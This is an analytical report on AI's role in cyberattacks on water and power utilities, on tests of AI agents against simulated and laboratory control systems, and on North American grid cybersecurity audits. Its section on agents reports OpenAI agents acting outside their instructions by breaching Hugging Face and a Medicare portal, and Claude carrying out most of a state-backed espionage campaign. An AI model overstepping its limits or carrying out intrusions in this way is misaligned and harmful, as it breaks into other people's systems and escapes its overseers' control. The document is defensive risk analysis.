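After a breach at the California utility Cal Water in June, a hacking group called Handala published five gigabytes of the company's data and repeated a report that about 20,000 customers had lost their water, according to The National (2026). It then denied having cut them off and blamed the company's own specialists for the disruption. Handala had reasons to want to look both capable and restrained, so its statements are poor evidence of what happened to the water supply.

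The most detailed later findings are in *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), published on 30 November by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The report traces a set of rented servers to CyberAv3ngers, which had spent 18 months building them up and loading them with ordinary commercial engineering software, according to IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026). The group's targets were water and energy organisations in the United States and Britain.

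This activity ran from January 2025 to July 2026, according to ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026), although Geller (2026) calls it a new campaign in *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities*. Unit 42 therefore seems to have documented preparation for attacks that were already public, and its report should not count as evidence of a further wave.

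Unit 42's findings appear to conflict with CSIS's judgment that the water attacks were neither well planned nor sophisticated, but both could be right about different stages of the attacks. The group prepared its equipment for a year and a half, then apparently used it against whichever poorly protected sites it could find. The head of an association of rural water systems in Arkansas told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the attackers were going after "whatever they can".

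### The British power plant

The Telegraph reported on 22 August that Iran-backed hackers had broken into a British power plant, which then shut down for four days. Sabin (2026), in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, repeats the newspaper's statement that the shutdown did not affect the wider power supply. She adds that the type of plant and the devices the hackers reached were still unknown. It is unclear whether the hackers stopped the plant or its operators shut it down as a precaution, as Colonial Pipeline's operators did in 2021.

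A grid that meets the N-1 criterion should absorb the loss of one power plant, so the lack of any wider effect in Britain only weakly supports the redundancy claim. The case does show that an intrusion can keep a plant out of service longer than many accidents do. A grid can usually replace one plant for four days, but replacing several at once would be harder because each loss uses up reserves needed to cover the others.

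Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin that he had "medium confidence" that the same group was behind the American and British attacks. Unit 42 later found that CyberAv3ngers had targeted British energy organisations, which makes this more plausible but does not show that the group shut down this particular plant.

### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

The best official evidence of AI's involvement is a separate advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), issued on 19 August by the National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI and two government departments responsible for energy and the environment. Attackers were using AI to write and quickly revise scripts against a widely used family of Siemens controllers. They drew on public information about known weaknesses and disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. The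 sectors they targeted most included energy, water, chemicals, food and manufacturing.

Besides writing code, the attackers read data from controllers and in some cases changed it, according to the agencies, which judged that they were probably studying the sites, testing their tools and preparing to cause disruption later. The agencies did not report any plant stoppages or equipment damage. They listed "cascading impacts across interconnected systems" among the possible consequences of a successful attack.

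This counts as an AI-assisted attack rather than an autonomous one, because the agencies do not describe an agent that chose the targets or decided what to do next. They also do not explain how they recognised the scripts as AI-written. CERT Polska had judged that one destructive script in the Polish attacks was probably AI-written.

The agencies named no country. Sabin's article connects the scripts to the water attacks by describing the Siemens controller as a kind of device that played a key role in them. PLCs in general did play that role, but the July notice from the FBI and EPA concerned Rockwell Automation controllers, and the FBI had seen the behaviour only on those. A connection remains possible, because the Iranian-affiliated group in the April advisory had also targeted Siemens equipment by July. A later CPO Magazine report, apparently citing CISA, states that attackers often use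 AI to write their scripts. If CISA meant the July intruders, that would be the most direct link so far between AI and the water attacks, though it would show only that AI assisted the attackers.

Other findings suggest that the attackers did not need much help from AI. The seven agencies do not mention AI in their account of how the Iranian-affiliated group worked. IntelFusions reports that Unit 42 found "hands-on-keyboard" interference with controllers, meaning that a person was typing the commands. The group used the manufacturers' engineering software. It had also begun preparing by January 2025, when AI agents were much less capable, and had broken into similar equipment in 2023.

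AI could still have saved the attackers time. Mueller told Sabin that hackers used to need the device itself, or long study of its manuals, to attack it successfully. Other specialists she interviewed agreed that AI reduces the time and expertise needed but doesn't fundamentally change how the break-ins work. Most of them work for companies that sell security products, but the agencies reached the same conclusion in August.

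Attackers can't learn from a controller's manual what the device runs at a particular site, so they have to find that out another way. In July, the intruders mostly locked operators out, which requires little understanding of the water system behind the controller. Writing the program that overrode safety limits at one American site must have required more, and the agencies have not reported that AI was involved there.

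### Agents that did most of the work

The clearest cases involving AI agents come from outside the utility sector. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that attackers had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and a few of the intrusions succeeded.

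People chose the targets, but the model then did 80 to 90 percent of the work, by Anthropic's estimate. They stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. The model's mistakes slowed them down. It sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret it had discovered, so someone had to check its results. Anthropic closed the accounts, notified the victims and worked with the authorities.

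The attackers aimed to steal information, and Anthropic did not report that the model had reached any industrial equipment. Chemical manufacturers run such equipment, so an intrusion like this could conceivably be a first step towards reaching it, but the attackers would still have had to get from the office network to the plant.

In two later cases, agents acted outside their instructions. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data online. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

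Both were intrusions into data systems, with no known effect on physical equipment. They matter here because the usual reasons for restraint, such as fear of retaliation or of the police, would not reliably stop an agent that broke into a system as a side effect of another task. But such an agent would have no particular reason to cause a blackout, and could cause one by accident only if it reached critical equipment and operated it incorrectly.

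### The cases by AI's role

| Case | AI's role | Who was responsible | Physical equipment | Did harm spread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering with US controllers, from March 2026 | None reported | Iranian-affiliated group, according to seven US agencies | Yes | No sign of it |
| US water systems, July 2026 | Possibly assisted; no evidence of agents | Iran suspected, no formal attribution | Yes | Many separate local outages |
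| British power plant, summer 2026 | None reported | Iran-backed hackers, according to the Telegraph | Plant shut for four days | No |
| Scripts for Siemens controllers, August 2026 | Assisted | No one named | Controllers reached, no disruption reported | No |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Agentic | Chinese state group, according to Anthropic | None reported | No sign of it |
| Hugging Face | Agentic | OpenAI's agents | None reported | No sign of it |
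| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Agentic | An OpenAI agent | None reported | Minor direct effects |

No publicly known attack has both interrupted a physical service and been carried out mostly by AI agents. Published evidence suggests that people directed the attacks that interrupted service, and the attacks carried out mostly by agents reached only data.

### How much weight the record can bear

Three agentic cases are too few to show that agents rarely reach physical equipment. If one in five such intrusions did, the chance of seeing none in three would still be about even (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). That calculation also assumes the three are a random sample of what agents might do, but the espionage campaign was meant to collect information and the other two apparently had nothing to do with utilities. The three cases are therefore weak evidence of how well an agent would do if someone directed it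 at a power grid.

Agents' involvement is also much easier to establish when the company running the model investigates. Anthropic could examine what its model had done step by step, while a water utility has only the traces on its own network. If the attackers ran a downloadable model on their own computers, no AI company would have a record either. The lack of evidence for agents in the July attacks is therefore only moderate evidence that none were used. A stronger reason to doubt that agents were involved is that the attackers' long preparation and track record already explain what they did.

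Although Iran's role is uncertain, the attacks on the water systems are good evidence about how small utilities cope, because the pumps stopped and staff ran them by hand. Attribution matters more for predicting further attacks, since a state at war might stop when the war ends, but a criminal group that had bought or copied its tools might continue.

The July attacks show that an attacker can disrupt dozens of utilities within two days, and there is no sign that this required an AI agent. An agent's ability to work on many sites at once would therefore add less than expected against small, similar and exposed utilities. An agent could add more by learning enough about a particular plant to do lasting damage, where human attackers have repeatedly fallen short. Researchers have started to test whether agents can do this on simulated plants and laboratory equipment, where every step the agent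 takes can be recorded.

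## Tests of AI agents against simulated and laboratory control systems

In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute had Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview attack two simulated networks. The model took over one, a company's office network, in three of ten attempts. It could not complete the attack on the other, Cooling Tower, which includes an industrial control system. A newer version of the model later completed both attacks.

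Specialists call a simulated network of this kind a cyber range. Tests in ranges and laboratories provide direct evidence of how much an agent can do alone, including how well it can learn an unfamiliar site, a slow task that held back human attackers in Ukraine and Poland. Testing whether a failure would then spread is much harder.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The office range, called The Last Ones, has about 20 computers. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which the AI Security Institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt started with access to the network and was limited to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The range had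 no defenders or defensive software, and actions that would normally set off an alarm carried no penalty.

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower, a shorter range, as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the IT part of the range and never reached the controllers, so the institute cautioned that the failure did not necessarily show the model was bad at attacking OT.

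The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives an earlier count for GPT-5.5 of two of ten on The Last Ones and no success at Cooling Tower.

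To complete a long attack, an agent must be reliable at every step. If all 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and independent, an agent would need a success rate of about 96 percent per step to finish three times in ten, and about 98 percent to finish six times in ten. A small gain in reliability can therefore double the number of completed attacks. On the same assumption, completing the seven steps of Cooling Tower three times in ten would take only about 84 percent per step, so its steps were probably harder for the model on average. These figures are rough because real steps differ in difficulty and ten attempts is a small sample, with three successes compatible with a true rate from about 7 to 65 percent.

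### Zero Energy

The institute's hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, not a power system, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike in earlier ranges, the designers planted no weak route for models to find, so a model could succeed only by finding weaknesses the designers had missed.

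The AI Security Institute published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra, its predecessor, did so in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated technical fault cut the twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although the institute thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

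GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9 points out that news reports contrasting those five hours with the five months spent building the test were comparing two different tasks, passing a test and building one. Twelve successes in twelve runs don't prove that the model always succeeds, since a model with a true success rate of 78 percent would succeed in all twelve about one time in 20.

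Several conditions favoured the models. The AI Security Institute tested them without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The range had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They still had no passwords, but they began roughly where an intruder would be after getting a first foothold.

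The models had no internet access, which made the task harder. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so an attacker had less to search but also fewer ways in.

Because of the setup error, the test is weak evidence about breaking into a network from outside and much stronger evidence about taking one over once inside. The institute plans to test the two abilities separately in the next version. Taking over a network from inside is probably the more worrying ability for utilities. The intruders in Ukraine and Poland presumably spent much of their time inside, before acting, on the kind of exploration that the Astra models completed in hours or days.

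The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. Earlier models had mostly applied known techniques. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) concludes that such progress changes the risks for every organisation.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports more mixed results for one of the same models. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking ability, worked with OpenAI to test the model on 226 challenges involving current commercial software and hardware, again with no planted weakness. GPT-6 Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several previously unknown flaws in widely used products. It solved none of the challenges in the most difficult group, and Irregular concluded that the model's abilities did not extend to fully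 hardened targets.

That conclusion looks hard to reconcile with a perfect record on Zero Energy. A likely explanation is that Irregular's challenges mostly concern individual products, while a company network can also fail because of how its products are set up and connected. This second problem is common at utilities, which often connect old control equipment to newer office systems.

Both sets of testers also had trouble predicting what would be hard. Irregular had sorted its challenges by expected difficulty, but GPT-6 Astra solved more of the "hard" ones (39 percent) than the "medium" ones (30 percent). The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he had expected Zero Energy to hold out for much longer. Engineers who judge a control system too complicated for an agent may be misjudging the difficulty too.

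### Moving real equipment

Agents have also operated physical machinery in a laboratory. In October 2026, the American consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton reported tests of leading AI models in its isolated operational technology (OT) laboratory. The models met every objective in eight scenarios, according to *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026). They started from a compromised point at the edge of the network and reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They navigated unfamiliar industrial systems, changed their approach when blocked, and moved equipment within minutes.

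*Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes* (Daws, 2026) applies the 16-minute figure to both the breach and the manipulation of equipment. Townsend, whose wording is more specific, applies it only to reaching the control network, so that is the safer reading.

This test is relevant to the redundancy claim, which assumes that sites differ too much for an attacker to hit many at once. If agents can understand an unfamiliar control system in minutes, those differences will delay an attacker much less than they used to.

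However, a system that is new to an agent is not necessarily hard to work out. Manufacturers publish manuals for common industrial products, and a model may well have learned from them in training. A working plant also has far more local facts to learn than a laboratory, such as which pump fills which tank and how long the town can manage without it. The eight scenarios show that agents can reach and move equipment, but they are too few to estimate how often agents would do so at a utility.

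Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the results, because it gains when customers believe that AI attackers are fast and that its own defences work. Its *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* advertises an OT security laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, alongside the firm's security services. This does not make the results false, and Cooling Tower gives some independent support for the claim that agents can reach industrial controls. But no comparable independent result confirms that agents can move real equipment.

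### Attack plans that nobody carried out

Frenos, another company that sells security services, tested only whether models could plan an attack on an industrial system. It gave ten models information about possible targets and asked them to work out the steps to a set objective. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* that 2,520 of the nearly 17,000 tests were attempts at a complete plan.

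Three of the ten models succeeded in roughly 90 percent of their attempts. Three others, which Frenos also considered among the most capable, succeeded in only 17.9 to 31.9 percent. Among models that anyone can download, the best foreign one succeeded in 36.2 percent of its attempts and the best American one in 5.2 percent. If Frenos divided the attempts evenly, each model made 252, too many for chance to explain gaps this large.

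Frenos did not name the models, which makes the gaps between their scores hard to interpret. Some models may have scored badly because they could not plan the attack, and others because their safety training led them to refuse. An attacker who got around the refusals would benefit from the models that had refused, but not from those that could not plan the attack.

A good plan also doesn't guarantee a successful attack, because errors like Claude's false passwords in the 2025 espionage campaign become apparent only when someone tries to use the results. Frenos's models received information that a real attacker would have to collect. The 90 percent figure therefore applies to a narrower task than the headline on Sabin's article suggests.

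Researchers have also tested AI assistance on real controllers. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes a report that Claude could help hackers develop strategies against a type of PLC that water utilities use. Two weeks earlier, US agencies had found AI-written scripts in use, which is consistent with this finding. However, the finding concerns help for a human attacker rather than an agent acting alone.

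| Test | Starting access | Defenders | Result | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (simulated office network) | Access to the network | None | Mythos Preview 3 of 10; newer version 6 of 10; GPT-5.5 3 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens per attempt |
| Cooling Tower (simulated industrial site) | Access to the network | None | Mythos Preview failed; newer version 3 of 10 | No clear figure |
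| Zero Energy (simulated office network) | Extra internal access by mistake; no passwords | Automated controls only | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11; GPT-5.6 Sol none | Medians of 15.4 hours and $168; 42.6 hours and $429 |
| Irregular's challenges (commercial products) | Varied | No clear account | GPT-6 Astra 86 of 226; GPT-5.6 Sol 34 of 226 | No clear figure |
| Booz Allen's OT laboratory (physical equipment) | A foothold at the network's edge | No clear account | Every objective in eight scenarios | Just over 16 minutes to the control network |
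| Frenos (planning only) | Information about the target | Not applicable | About 90 percent for three of ten models; 5.2 to 36.2 percent for others | No clear figure |

### From entering a network to spreading a failure

An agent trying to cause a cascading failure would have to enter a network, reach the controllers, operate equipment, and cause a failure that spreads. News reports often treat an agent that completes one of these steps as if it had completed all four.

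Most tests on these ranges gave agents a foothold in the network, so fewer tested whether they could break in. One exception is a separate Booz Allen test of 18 models on an office network, reported in The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. In the harder version, the models had to break in from outside without a stolen password, and only Claude Mythos succeeded. Agents have been tested much more on attacking from inside a network, which the best models now do reliably when nobody is trying to stop them.

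The evidence that agents can reach controllers comes from Cooling Tower and the Booz Allen laboratory. In both cases the agent started with access or a foothold, and the target was a small imitation of a real industrial site.

Only the Booz Allen test involved moving physical equipment. A laboratory test may have no goal beyond making a machine move, but at a working plant, relief valves, safety systems and operators then act to prevent harm. An agent that matched the attackers at the smaller Polish heat plant would cause a serious incident at one site, but not a cascade.

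No published test has measured whether an agent can cause a failure that spreads. In grid simulations such as Huang and colleagues', the attacker already has access, while tests of agents use a realistic attacker but don't model the grid around the target. A combined test would connect a simulated control network to a detailed grid model and have trained operators run it while an agent attacked. Until someone does this, no agent will have had the opportunity to cause a cascade, so the lack of one in agent tests is no evidence for the redundancy claim.

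Multiplying success rates from the first three stages also does not give the chance of a cascade. Even if an agent could take over one power station every time, a grid that meets the N-1 criterion should survive the loss. To cause a wider failure, the agent would have to affect several sites together or interfere with the protection between them, and these tests do not measure how well an agent would do either.

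### How far a range resembles a utility

The lack of active defenders is the most important difference between these ranges and a well-run utility. Booz Allen's research suggests that defenders could matter a great deal, but also that people may respond too slowly. In one test for a product that simulates AI attackers, the agents took over the network in six minutes, while the human response took 45 minutes from the first alert to a commander's approval, according to Booz Allen's *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight*. In other tests, the company's countermeasures against AI attackers cut their success by more than 95 percent, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided*.

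Both results could be accurate if the countermeasures acted without waiting for approval, but both also support buying the firm's products. Irregular's tests, which are more neutral, hint that ranges without defenders may exaggerate how quickly the danger to well-monitored networks is growing. GPT-6 Astra was far better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws and running long attacks, but hardly better at evasion, the category closest to hiding from defenders, where the two scored 52 and 51 percent.

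For many small utilities, though, an undefended range is fairly realistic. Few small towns can pay people to watch a network at night, and Zero Energy is probably better protected than the American water systems that intruders disrupted in July. The tests are least realistic for large transmission operators, where a failure could spread furthest.

Office ranges also don't reproduce how fragile industrial equipment can be. Unexpected traffic or commands can disrupt a control system, so even a failed attack might interrupt a service, as Sabin notes. A range that records only whether the agent reached its goal would count that attempt as harmless. An agent that tries many actions quickly could accidentally cause a local outage, which an attacker who wanted to stay hidden would have reason to avoid.

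A model's score depends heavily on the tools around it, so a low score is not good evidence that the model is safe. In Booz Allen's office-network test, Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th of 18, but the ranking no longer held once the firm paired the model with inexpensive attack software. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, told Sabin that a better set-up could have helped the models in his tests as well. The AI Security Institute found that performance on its older ranges would probably keep improving beyond the 100-million-token budget, and it describes the Zero Energy results as a lower bound on what the models can do.

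Low scores also go out of date quickly. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete with 80 percent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The estimate covers only self-contained tasks of 12 hours or less, and the institute does not know whether the faster pace will last. Still, Cooling Tower went from unsolved to solved between two versions of the same model, so one model's failure on an OT range is weak evidence of how the next will perform.

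A run on a range ends when the agent reaches its objective, but at a utility the staff then start to respond. They can disconnect the network, run equipment by hand and restore the controllers, as operators in Ukraine and Poland have shown. None of the published results shows how an agent would fare against this response, so even high scores give almost no evidence about whether operators can take over.

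How well the results carry over to the power grid also depends on whether grid operators maintain the defences that the ranges lack. In North America, auditors check operators' defences against the NERC CIP standards.

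## What compliance audits of the North American grid have found

US federal auditors have checked several electricity companies every year since fiscal 2016 against the NERC CIP standards, the mandatory cybersecurity rules for the North American bulk power system. Each year they find that the companies meet most of the requirements. They also keep finding companies that underestimate how much of the grid they control from one site, and so protect that site less than the rules require. This matters for cascading failures because an intruder or a software error in one control room can affect everything the room controls.

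### Who writes, approves and enforces the rules

NERC writes the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States. FERC can also order NERC to fill a gap in the standards. Either body can enforce them, but NERC delegates much of the checking and enforcement to six regional organisations. As of June 2025, about 1,673 US companies and public bodies had to comply, according to FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026).

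FERC auditors first request documents. They then interview staff, watch them work, inspect equipment in the field and, for some requirements, check a sample of records. The audits are confidential, and FERC publishes only an anonymized annual summary, such as *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025). FERC gives the number of companies audited only as "several", so readers can't tell how common a fault is.

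Companies also report their own violations. NERC submits proposed penalties to FERC, and in January 2019 it submitted a settlement in which companies it did not name agreed to pay $10 million for 127 violations of the CIP standards. NERC judged that most of the violations posed a minor or moderate risk individually, but that together they posed a serious risk.

### High, medium and low impact

The first eight cybersecurity standards, which FERC approved in January 2008, divided computer systems into critical and non-critical. Each company used its own method to decide which were critical, and the rest had no obligations at all. In 2013 FERC approved a new version with three tiers and one set of criteria for everyone. NERC's *Low Impact Criteria Review Report* (2022) describes the tiers roughly as follows:

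- High impact systems belong to control centres that run a large part of the grid.
- Medium impact systems belong to smaller control centres, the more important power stations, and substations on the main high-voltage routes or where many lines meet.
- Low impact systems are all the others on the bulk power system.

This change brought millions of devices under the rules. Low impact systems need only basic protection, while the upper tiers have many more requirements.

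NERC's rules cover a device if its loss or misuse would, within 15 minutes, affect equipment that the grid needs to run reliably. Companies must ignore any redundancy in the affected equipment when they apply this test, so they can't exempt a controller at one generator because another generator could take over. This is more cautious than the redundancy claim, which depends on the backup being available.

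The tiers do rely on redundancy, however. NERC's reviewers considered low impact systems "truly low impact" individually because a grid that meets the N-1 criterion can lose any one of them. In 2023, FERC's chairman, Willie Phillips, said that the vast majority of the bulk system's assets were in this bottom tier and that he expected their number to grow.

### What FERC's auditors keep finding

FERC's overall conclusion barely changed between 2024 and 2026. Most of the protections met the requirements, but some possible violations and security risks remained. The details of FERC's 2026 report, published on 13 October, come from *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, a summary by Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that sells compliance services.

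The most persistent problem is that companies put systems in the wrong tier. A control centre that runs generators moves from low to medium impact when it controls 1,500 megawatts or more within one of the large grids. In 2025, auditors found that some companies had left small generators on local distribution networks out of their totals. The auditors had encountered companies with more than 500 such generators, with a combined capacity of more than 1,700 megavolt-amperes, a unit close to the megawatt.

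The 2026 audits found a related mistake that no single company could easily see. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* reports two cases in which a parent company or shared contractor controlled several companies' generators from one control centre. If three companies each had 600 megawatts there, each would be far below the medium-impact threshold and would rate itself low impact. But the control centre would run 1,800 megawatts and should be rated medium impact. A fault at the control centre could affect all three companies' generators, even though their records would show them as separate.

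Losing that much would not necessarily cause a cascade. Virginia's grid absorbed the sudden loss of 1,500 megawatts of demand in July 2024. But the mistake weakens the first premise of the redundancy claim, that failures are mostly independent. Planners who rely on the companies' ratings may treat generators as independent when one control room runs them all.

FERC drew attention to the rule on adding up generation in 2017, eight years before its auditors reported companies getting it wrong. The 2024 edition included another mistake of the same type, in which companies treated one site as several control centres because they had divided its computer network. These findings suggest that publishing a lesson doesn't ensure the rest of the industry will apply it. They don't prove that anyone ignored a warning, because different companies may have been at fault each time.

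Some new generators had not been assigned to any tier. In 2026, auditors found solar, wind and battery plants that were selling power before their owners had registered with NERC or assessed their computer systems. Owners building in phases often planned to wait until the last phase was finished. One had operated above the size threshold for more than a year before registering.

Outside contractors were another source of violations. Companies may hire others to do the work that the standards require, but they remain responsible for it. One contractor did not complete a review of firewall rules and another missed a test that was due every 24 months, and in both cases the company had no reliable way of noticing. Another company handed most of its compliance programme to a contractor and did not check whether the work was being done. If several utilities depend on the same contractor, its neglect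 could leave them all with the same fault. FERC did not report such a case, but similarities in how contractors set up systems may have helped the intruders who attacked water systems in July 2026.

The 2025 findings on cloud services are harder to interpret. NERC wrote the original standards before companies commonly used these services, and the current standards still don't mention them. Auditors found two companies that used cloud services to control access to buildings or networks and couldn't show that they met the standards. Neither had a documented agreement with its provider about who was responsible for security, which was a real weakness. But a company with a careful agreement could still fail to show compliance, because it can't easily check the backgrounds of the provider's staff or inspect the provider's machines. NERC is revising the standards to deal with this.

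AI tools first appeared in FERC's audit findings in 2026, under the heading "super intelligence". Companies were using tools such as ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot in networks covered by the standards. They generally controlled the tools' access, but not all in the same way. Ampyx Cyber is concerned that a company approves a tool once and the supplier then changes the model or adds features, which may let the tool do things that nobody reviewed. This risk comes from a utility's own software, and FERC did not report that any of these tools had disrupted the grid.

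### Many low impact systems at once

The tiers work well for judging isolated failures but can mislead when several systems fail together. NERC studied data from utilities about their low impact sites and found that most were small enough that an intrusion at one would usually have only local effects. But it concluded that an attacker who controlled many of these sites in a coordinated way might cause an event across an entire interconnection, one of North America's four large grids.

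This conclusion comes from the organisation responsible for the grid's reliability rules, and it contradicts the strongest version of the redundancy claim. But "might" means only that the outcome is possible, without indicating how likely it is. An attacker would still have to gain control of enough sites and overcome load shedding and other protection.

In December 2020, investigators revealed that attackers had compromised SolarWinds Orion, a widely used program for managing networks. The incident showed how an attacker could get into many organisations through one supplier. Two months later, NERC's board ordered a broader review of low impact systems. The reviewers concluded that individual low impact systems were in the right tier, so they recommended keeping the tiers and strengthening the basic protection that all low impact systems receive.

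NERC has revised the standard that sets this basic protection, CIP-003, in two main steps. The first, CIP-003-9, covers suppliers who connect to a utility's equipment remotely. Utilities must be able to detect malicious traffic over these connections and disable the connections. NERC's staff recommended such controls in February 2020. FERC approved them in March 2023, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Approves Vendor-Focused Cybersecurity Protections for Low-Impact Systems* (2023). Certrec's *Most Significant NERC CIP Updates for 2026* lists them among the rules that utilities had to implement in 2026, about six years after the staff's recommendation.

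The later version, CIP-003-11, carries out the main recommendations of the 2022 review. Utilities will have to verify the identity of everyone who connects remotely, protect their login details in transit, and look for malicious traffic to and from low impact sites, not only on suppliers' connections. FERC expects these measures to make it harder to attack many small sites together or to use one to reach a more important system.

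FERC approved the new version on 19 March 2026, and its order took effect on 26 May. A separate implementation plan determines when utilities must comply, and the older version remains in force until then.

Everyone who commented on the proposal broadly agreed that coordinated attacks through remote access to many low impact systems were a risk to the whole grid. The commenters included the utilities' trade associations, which supported the new rules although their members will have to pay for them. FERC estimated the initial cost at about $34,000 for each of 406 small organisations.

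Two individuals, Tammer Haddad and Michael Ravnitzky, objected that the rules would require a utility to detect an intruder but set no deadline for responding. Haddad cited the Volt Typhoon intrusions as an example of what can happen when detection does not lead to action. FERC replied that utilities must already have a plan for responding to incidents. It declined to add requirements but encouraged NERC to recommend response times in future guidance.

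The objection seems strong, because a response plan could satisfy the standard and still be too slow to contain an attack on many sites. But strict deadlines would also be risky, since a hurried shutdown can interrupt a service the intruder had not touched, as happened at Colonial Pipeline.

### Monitoring inside the network

The standards now in force concentrate on the edge of a protected network, where a utility checks incoming traffic. They do not require the utility to monitor activity inside the network. An intruder who gets past the edge, or someone with legitimate access such as an employee or a supplier, can therefore cause harm without passing another check.

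FERC ordered NERC in January 2023 to close this gap. The resulting standard, CIP-015-1, requires utilities to collect data on traffic inside the network, and to detect and evaluate unusual activity. FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025) explains that the aim is to notice an attack before the intruder gains control of equipment. Utilities must also keep the relevant records and protect them from deletion or alteration, which could help investigators determine whether an attack caused an outage.

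When FERC approved this standard in June 2025, it also told NERC to extend the monitoring to the systems that control access to networks and buildings. An intruder who took over one of these systems could enter the protected network as a trusted user. NERC submitted the extended version, CIP-015-2, a year later, and FERC approved it on 10 August 2026.

Utilities have years to comply. Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline* lists the compliance dates and says the August approval did not change them.

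| Standard | What it adds | Systems covered | FERC approval | When utilities must comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIP-003-9 | Control over suppliers' remote access | Low impact | March 2023 | 2026 |
| CIP-003-11 | Identity checks for remote users; wider detection of malicious traffic | Low impact | March 2026 | Later, under a separate implementation plan |
| CIP-015-1 | Monitoring inside protected networks | High impact, and medium impact with outside network connections | June 2025 | October 2028 for control centres; October 2030 for other sites |
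| CIP-015-2 | Monitoring of systems that control access | Access systems linked to those above | August 2026 | October 2029 for control centres; October 2031 for other sites |

Almost nine years will have passed between FERC's original order and the last of these deadlines. Some of that time is reasonable, because badly installed monitoring equipment can disturb a control system, and staff need time to learn what normal traffic looks like. Companies can start early, but the first deadline is 22 months away. At the pace the AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026, the length of hacking task a model can complete would double more than four times by then.

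NERC has acknowledged the problem, and in January 2026 it published the CIP Roadmap, a plan for developing the standards. Soo Jin Kim, a NERC vice president, said that the grid's operating environment was changing faster than the standards, the American Public Power Association reported. In the plan, NERC also notes that the grid increasingly depends on low impact systems, according to Georgoulis in *CIP Roadmap*.

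### What the standards do not cover

US law excludes local distribution from the bulk power system. The standards generally apply to equipment that operates or connects at 100 kilovolts or more, so they don't cover most of the lines and substations that deliver power to homes. In the United States, an attack like the one on Ukraine's distribution companies in 2015 could mostly hit equipment that FERC's CIP auditors never examine. An outage on that equipment would be less likely to spread than one on the transmission grid, but could still be serious for the people affected.

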